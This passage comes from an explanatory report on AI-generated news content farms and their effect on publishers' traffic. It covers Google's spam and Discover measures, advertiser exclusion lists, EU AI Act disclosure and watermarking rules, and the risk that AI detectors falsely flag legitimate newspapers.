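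The French data put a rough upper limit on how much traffic the farms divert from news sites. If every page view on the measured AI sites in October 2025 had gone to a news site instead, news sites would have had 2.5% more page views. With twice as many daily visitors, as in April 2026, the figure would be about 5%. The real loss is probably smaller, because many people who tap on a frightening headline in Discover would otherwise have tapped on something else or put the phone down.

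Some newsrooms can suffer serious losses even when the average is 2.5%. A farm that calls itself a local news site and rewrites one paper's stories competes with that paper alone for a few thousand readers. Acrimed notes that job cuts and mergers had weakened local news in France before the automated sites appeared.

### Emptied titles

Some newsrooms lose control of their name. At the publications that Brown Brothers Media bought, generated text gained credibility from the work of founders who had nothing to do with it.

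Other publishers have put their own names on such sites. Three of the sites that Google removed from Discover carried the names of Reworld Media's magazines Marie France, Modes & Travaux and Pleine Vie. A subcontractor called SICESI ran the sites hosted at newspapers' addresses, including one called "journaldesseniors" ("seniors' newspaper"). A reader who sees a newspaper's name in the address will reasonably assume that its journalists wrote the page. The publisher gains some advertising money but risks losing the trust that brings people to its real journalism.

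### Losses to AI answers in search

Newsrooms also lose visitors when Google's AI Overviews answer a question and readers don't click through to the article. Publishers often complain about Overviews and content farms together, but Overviews would reduce visits even without the farms.

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of sites. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. These figures include losses from every cause, including content farms, AI answers and changes in what people search for.

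Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-like search, in France on 22 July 2026, according to mind Media (2026). Médiamétrie measured the AI sites' audience in October 2025 and April 2026, before the launch, so the Overviews cannot have affected either figure. Switzerland had Overviews from March 2025. The Swiss newspaper Le Temps told mind Media that the share of people who clicked through from news searches had since fallen by 40%, though its total audience was stable.

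The two problems should also look different in a publisher's statistics. Jürg Tschirren of the Swiss public broadcaster SRF describes a "crocodile effect" in *Internet du zéro clic*. Before Overviews, a site's appearances in search results and its clicks rose and fell together. Afterwards the two lines on a graph moved apart like jaws, because Google still showed the site but fewer people clicked. If a farm's copy replaces the original in the results, the original should appear less often, and both lines should fall. The test isn't perfect, because a copy that only pushes the original from first place to third would also reduce its clicks without removing it from the results.

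Judging by the available numbers, AI answers seem to take far more traffic from most publishers than content farms do. The entire audience of French farms could account for only a few per cent of news page views, while Le Temps lost 40% of its clicks from news searches. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers all page views and the second only search. A farm could still take more traffic than AI answers do from a small newsroom whose stories it copies every day.

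### Can readers tell?

Many people evidently don't notice that a site is machine-written. The best sign of this is the 30,000 Wikipedia references to these sites, because editors are supposed to judge a source reliable before adding it. Editors may have added some references before a site changed hands and began to publish generated text, and some site owners may have added links to their own pages, but 30,000 is still a lot for editors to have missed.

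The largest experiment in this area tested pictures rather than articles. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short quiz. Half of them saw three pairs of photographs and had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither were AI-generated. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. About 2% got all three pairs right, and more than a third got none.

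Readers may do better with text, because an article offers other clues, such as a byline that can't be traced to a real person or a governor named Jane Doe. But a reader who spends 25 seconds on each page is unlikely to look up the author.

### What a warning does to trust

Campante and colleagues studied how people react when they discover that they cannot tell real from fake. Half of the participants took an easier quiz, naming the countries where similar photographs were taken, and got 88% right. The researchers compared them with the other half to separate the effect of the warning about fakes from the effect of doing a quiz.

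People who had tried to spot AI pictures worried more about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary between people). Their trust in the media fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 in the paper's abstract, but it fell for every outlet in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

Over the next three days, daily visits to the newspaper by readers who had seen the warning rose by about 2.5% compared with the other group. Five months later, roughly 29 in every 1,000 of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 41 in the other group. The researchers estimate that keeping these subscribers was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

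According to the researchers, people can trust a newspaper less and still read it more because they compare it with other sources. Suppose a reader thinks a good newspaper is right 95% of the time and an unknown site 80% of the time. After the warning, those estimates might fall to 93% and 60%. The newspaper's lead would grow from 15 points to 33, so it would be worth more to the reader than before.

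The results probably don't apply to most people who read content farms. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits barely changed. The warning therefore helped a trusted newspaper keep its regular readers, with no sign that it attracted people who rarely read one. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern, so the worry may not last.

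### Does demand limit misinformation?

Sceptics argue that content farms matter less than one might expect from how many there are, because demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people take in. The web held far more false stories than anyone could read long before language models. Most people have limited time and get their news from a few familiar sources, and those who want false stories could always find them. Making such stories cheaper to produce therefore shouldn't make people read many more. *Echoes of Doubt*, a paper on teaching people to recognise false news, cites a 2022 study by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier for one premise of this argument, that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed.

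The French data support the sceptics on attention. The AI sites received about 1% as much time as news sites, and much of what people read there was presumably ordinary news in a worse form. On any given day, 84% of their visitors also opened a news site, compared with 36% of all internet users, so most had a chance to see a better account of the same events. Audience also lagged behind supply in 2025, when Next's list grew almost ninefold but the monthly audience of the measured sites stayed between 13.8 and 16 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the newly listed sites were not measured, and many may not have been new.

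The argument fits less well with how people reach the sites, because it assumes that readers choose what they read, but Google's systems choose what appears in Discover. A pensioner who opens a story there about the government taking his savings may have had no interest in false news. The farms' audience on Discover is limited by how often Google recommends them, which can change quickly. Their reported daily audience roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, while the number of measured sites rose only from 186 to 232. Some of the increase may come from the new panel.

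Averages also give little information about the people most exposed. About 280,000 daily visitors (16%) saw no news site that day. Nobody has published how much they read on the farms or what they believed afterwards.

The sceptics' argument is also about false stories, but newsrooms lose readers to accurate copies too. People in New Rochelle wanted to know about the crime Cox reported, and an accurate rewrite could tell them as well as his article did.

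A content farm can spread a story with few readers of its own if someone with a larger audience repeats it. Most Americans who came across CitizenWatchReport's claim about the senators' hotels probably never visited the site, so a count of its visitors would not have included them.

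## What platforms, advertisers and governments do about it

Content farms depend on other companies for readers and money, and often on Google for both. Google's rules therefore affect them more directly than most laws do, although since August 2026 EU law has required publishers to label some AI-generated news.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the rule extends an older one on automatically generated content and applies whether people, programs or both produced the pages. A content farm could therefore break the rule even if it paid freelancers to write its pages, and a newsroom could publish useful AI-written articles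 without breaking it.

The examples in Google's spam policies cover most of the methods that content farms use. They include generating many pages with AI "without adding value for users", copying feeds and disguising the text with synonyms or translation, combining passages from several pages, and creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Other rules forbid filling an expired domain with worthless pages and republishing other sites' articles with slight changes.

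It is harder to judge whether a page adds value than whether AI wrote it. A detector could recognise the rewrites on Prototype.Press as AI text, but a program would have to find the original articles to establish that the rewrites added nothing. AI text by itself doesn't seem to count against a page. Position Zéro's *Google pénalise-t-il le contenu IA ?* (2026) reports that the search-tool company Ahrefs studied 331,000 pages and found no automatic exclusion of AI content, which is consistent with this rule.

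Google enforces its policies with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. It also releases "spam updates", the second of which in 2026 ran for about two days in June, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026). Another followed from 18 to 21 August. Google said at an event in Europe that it now releases more of these updates because there is so much more new content, and that it uses AI to catch more spam (Schwartz, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, 2026). *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes signs that the August update mainly affected mass-produced AI pages.

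Neither update stopped the business from growing. In September, after both updates, DoubleVerify counted more than four times as many ad requests to "AI slop" pages as in January. This comparison doesn't measure how well the updates worked, because the September figure might have been higher without them and some of these pages get their visitors from social networks.

### Discover

*Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025) reports that in November 2025 one of the top stories in the British version of Google Discover falsely said that people over 60 could get a free television licence. The story came from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject", and 2.95 million people could see it. Another 1.85 million viewed a false story about bus passes, which dozens of sites carried.

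Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, thinks the operators were probably buying lapsed web addresses. Manach told Waugh that some French operators also create a "spark" for new articles by posting links in Facebook groups or paying for fake clicks, so that Discover's system treats the articles as popular.

Google has to act quickly to hurt such an operator, because a new web address pays for itself after about 5,000 views. The site with the television licence story would have recovered that cost if only one in 590 of the people who could see the headline had opened it. Even after Google removes a site from Discover, the operator can still reach readers who have switched on notifications. In the Pushpaganda fraud, according to PYMNTS, these notifications bypassed ad blockers and continued across browser sessions.

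Google promised a fix that November and has changed Discover several times since. Google (2026) said its February update would reduce sensational content and show more original articles from sites with expertise. According to Le Fil IA, Google quietly changed three of its rules in early October, and now penalises invented author profiles, favours human work over automatically produced pages, and tells publishers to check AI-generated content for accuracy by hand before publishing it. Unlike the 2024 rule, these changes take into account how a publisher made a page.

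Google removed the nine large French sites from Discover through a manual action on the night of 3 to 4 November. Its email to one of the publishers mentioned scaled content abuse and cloaking (showing Google's crawler a different page from the one readers see). Eight of the nine had regularly been among Discover's ten most recommended AI news sites. But Next's list has nearly 20,000 sites, far too many to handle individually.

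Some of Google's rules are also weaker in Europe. Its site reputation policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to benefit from its own good ranking, which could include a subcontractor's articles published under a newspaper's web address. Google can manually penalise such pages in search results outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Within the area, it only ranks them separately from the main site, unless they break another rule.

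Google presented its latest measures in Zurich on 4 December 2026. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Discover, which a year earlier had taken little from search ranking, now applies the signals Google Search uses to detect AI slop. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) adds that an eligibility check filters out policy violations and low-quality content.

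Google said in one of its slides, without giving figures, that user complaints and negative reactions to stories had since "decreased substantially". This may well be true, but people complain only about stories they recognise as bad. A reader who opens an accurate rewrite of a local paper's exclusive has no reason to complain, even though the paper loses the visit.

Nobody seems to have published how many of the removed sites return under new addresses. Google evidently expects some to, because its policies forbid opening new sites to continue a banned practice, and operators who do so risk exclusion from Discover. The best evidence is anecdotal reports of operators who move after someone exposes them. Manach could probably produce a figure, since he already links sites through their owners and advertising accounts. The French audience data show only that the farms' total audience did not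 shrink between October 2025 and April 2026.

Google also seems to act on some sites only when journalists ask about them, as with National Today. After 404 Media asked about two sites, results from them also disappeared from some searches, although Google did not confirm that it had taken any action.

### Advertising

Advertisers can refuse to bid for space on content farms, for example by using NewsGuard's list of these sites in a buying platform such as The Trade Desk. When an ad request arrives, the platform checks the page's address against the list and does not bid for the advertiser if it finds a match. Other advertisers can still bid for the space, so a farm loses much of its income only if many advertisers use such a list.

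A list is also always somewhat out of date. The number of active farms missing from it is roughly:

missing sites = new sites per month × average number of months until listing

NewsGuard was finding about 400 sites a month in March 2026. If 400 open each month and analysts take a month to find each one, 400 farms are missing from the list at any time. If they take three months, 1,200 are missing, compared with the 3,006 listed. An operator who moves to a new address starts the delay again.

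The formula counts only the farms that NewsGuard eventually finds, which are probably a minority. Even if every site on NewsGuard's July list had been French, it would have covered only a quarter of the sites on Next's list. The gap may matter less to advertisers, because many of the sites on Next's list probably earn their money from links and show few advertisements.

There seems to be no independent test of these lists, and the sellers' own figures can't replace one. In a simple test, an advertiser could run half of a campaign with the exclusion list and half without it, then use Next's list to count how many advertisements in each half appeared on farms.

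Advertising networks can also refuse to work with a site. In 2023, Google's rules barred its advertisements from pages of spammy automatically generated text, yet Google served about nine in ten of the advertisements that NewsGuard found on AI content farms that year. Closing an operator's advertising account might work better than removing individual sites, because one account often serves many sites. The operator could open another account under a different name, though that takes more effort than buying a new web address for $10.

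Advertisers could instead bid only on sites they have approved. This would solve the delay, but a new local newspaper would earn nothing from them until they approved it.

In a July 2026 report, the French senators Lafon and colleagues recommend a legal duty to show advertisers where their advertisements appear and to let them exclude disinformation sites. They would also make this exclusion a condition of advertising by the state and public bodies. Aude Favre told the senators that advertisers lacked an incentive, which these measures might provide. But a farm that accurately rewrites other people's stories isn't a disinformation site, so it could keep its advertisements.

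### The European duty to disclose AI text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to tell readers when AI has written or altered a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) interprets this broadly in its guidelines, where one example is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

The disclosure must be easy to notice by the time readers first see the text, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough. The site for Digne-les-Bains would probably not meet this requirement, because it discloses only in its legal notice that a program writes its articles.

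Publishers don't need to label the text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content, as long as a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says that a review must at least include fact-checking. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. This exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it.

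The law treats checked and unchecked text differently, which is sensible because a check could catch many errors. But readers can't see whether anyone checked. A farm could claim that a person reviews everything and name an invented editor, as the South Florida Standard did with Sofia Delgado. To test the claim, an authority would have to ask for proof.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. At $2 per thousand page views, the average site in the French sample would take in about $17,000 a year, and 3% of that is about $515. Checking articles at $1.50 each would cost a site that publishes 53 a day more than this within a week. Operators with many sites have a higher turnover, and authorities might fine them more than once, but a single fine would rarely cost a small operator as much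 as obeying the law.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, according to *You talkin to me*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Anyone can complain to them, including a newspaper whose articles a farm has copied, but the authorities still have to find the operator, which can require a full investigation. The duty is four months old, and no compliance figures seem to exist yet.

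A farm that clearly labelled every article as AI-generated would obey the disclosure law and no longer meet NewsGuard's definition of an AI content farm, but it could still take other people's reporting and invent quotations. The law doesn't require publishers to label articles from before August, and it doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it.

### Copyright and press status

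Copyright generally protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. A publisher therefore has a good case against a site like Lit Sports News, which copied an article word for word. The publisher can ask Google to remove the page from its search results, and Google may also rank the site's other pages lower if it receives many valid copyright requests about the site. A rewrite that shares few phrases with the original is a much harder case. Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether content farms infringe copyright when they rewrite news this way.

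French publishers have had an additional right in their articles since 2019. Lafon and colleagues want to combine it with an existing procedure against mirror sites (copies of sites that authorities have already blocked), so that publishers can get sites that copy their work blocked or removed from search results. They believe this needs no new law. The proposal should help against fake newspaper sites and plain copies, but a publisher would probably still have to show that a rewritten article copies one of its own.

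They also propose that the commission responsible for recognising press titles, a status that brings economic benefits, should refuse publications that use generative AI disproportionately and without real journalistic work. The commission already considered AI when it decided against Varactu, so the proposal would mostly turn an existing practice into a written rule. It can't affect the many farms that never apply for recognition.

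Another recommendation would extend offences such as defamation to unintentional cases in which an AI system produced the statement and negligence made it possible. This would help people harmed by AI-generated articles, because an operator could no longer escape liability by saying that nobody had read the article. These are all recommendations to the government and parliament, and none binds content farms yet.

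### Watermarks and provenance

Article 50 also requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The rule has applied to new systems since August, and older ones had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Sidley says companies might use watermarks, metadata (information attached to a file) or cryptographic records of origin.

Metadata is easy to lose. The plugin behind Prototype.Press extracts an article as plain text, so anything attached to the page stays behind.

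A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured words. In ordinary text, they make up about 50% of the words. If a 400-word article contains 260 of them (65%), that is 60 more than expected. Chance typically moves the count by about 10, so an excess of 60 almost certainly comes from a watermark.

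If a farm then uses a model without a watermark to rewrite the article, replacing 80% of the words, the share of favoured words falls to 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%, or 212 words. That is only 12 more than the 200 expected without a watermark, which could easily be chance. Operators can also avoid the watermark by running an open model on their own computers, as Storm-1516 does with Llama 3. Nobody seems to have tested whether watermarks help to identify content farms in practice.

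Provenance records could identify genuine reporting. A newspaper could publish a signed record of who wrote an article, when, and from which interviews and documents. A chatbot that found both the article and a farm's rewrite could then check which came first. Farms have no reason to keep honest records, but that matters less if enough newspapers do. At present a missing record isn't evidence that an article came from a farm, because most genuine news articles don't have one either.

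Search engines and chatbots could also treat several rewrites of one report as a single source. Metales and colleagues had some success with this, but only with a small model and planted claims. The method worked less well when the rewrites contained invented details.

### Browser warnings

The November 2025 version of Next's browser extension, which warns people when they open a site on its list, had more than 3,000 users on Chrome, according to ChromeBoard's *Alerte Sur Les Sites Gena*. Even if all of them had been among the 15.7 million people in France who visited an AI news site in October, only about one visitor in 5,000 would have seen a warning. Counting Firefox users would raise that share a little.

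People who install the extension already know about the problem, while the typical visitor to these sites is an older person who taps on a headline in Discover. The extension also can't warn people about headlines they see in the feed but don't open. A warning in Discover itself or in the browser would reach far more people, but the companies that make Discover and browsers would have to accept Next's judgement or build their own list.

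The extension sometimes flags legitimate sites. On Mozilla's *Đánh giá cho Alerte sur les sites GenAI*, a page of user reviews, the developer said these sites go on a list of exceptions, which had grown from 34 to 41. Next had listed 1,000 sites by early 2025, so the exceptions were at most about 4% of the list. The number of mistakes may be higher, because the developer can correct only those that someone notices.

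### False accusations

A wrongful penalty hurts a newspaper far more than a justified one hurts a content farm, because the farm can move to a new web address. In August 2025, more than two thirds of the Google traffic to the biggest news sites came from Discover, according to Chartbeat data that Waugh cites. Small publishers that depend on Discover as heavily could lose much of their income before anyone corrected a mistake.

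Judging whole sites instead of single articles prevents many of these errors. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles, a newspaper with 1,000 articles will have about ten flagged, too few to count as a substantial portion. But the mistakes cluster on particular sites. The free Pangram model wrongly flags 28.5% of human-written pages that mix English with another language, so a bilingual community newspaper with 1,000 articles would have about 285 flagged and would look like a farm. NewsGuard's analysts can catch such mistakes, but a search engine that judges millions of sites can't have people check each one.

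Writers who work in a second language may face a similar problem, because they often use common words and simple sentences, which detectors based on perplexity can mistake for AI writing. A reporter can show notes, recordings and earlier drafts as evidence of authorship, but only if someone asks before acting on the detector's score. Nobody seems to have counted how many writers or small publishers have lost work or income after being wrongly flagged.

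The strictest proposals would do the most harm to new publishers. Coles suggested that Google either go back to showing only trusted publishers in Discover or introduce much stronger filters. The first option would keep out most farms, but it would also keep out new local newspapers.

Quick appeals can limit the damage from mistaken penalties. When Google applies its site reputation policy to publishers in the European Economic Area, it promises them a prompt answer with reasons and access to outside dispute resolution. The nine French sites have to change their content before they can ask for a review, but a newspaper that Google had penalised by mistake would not know what to change.
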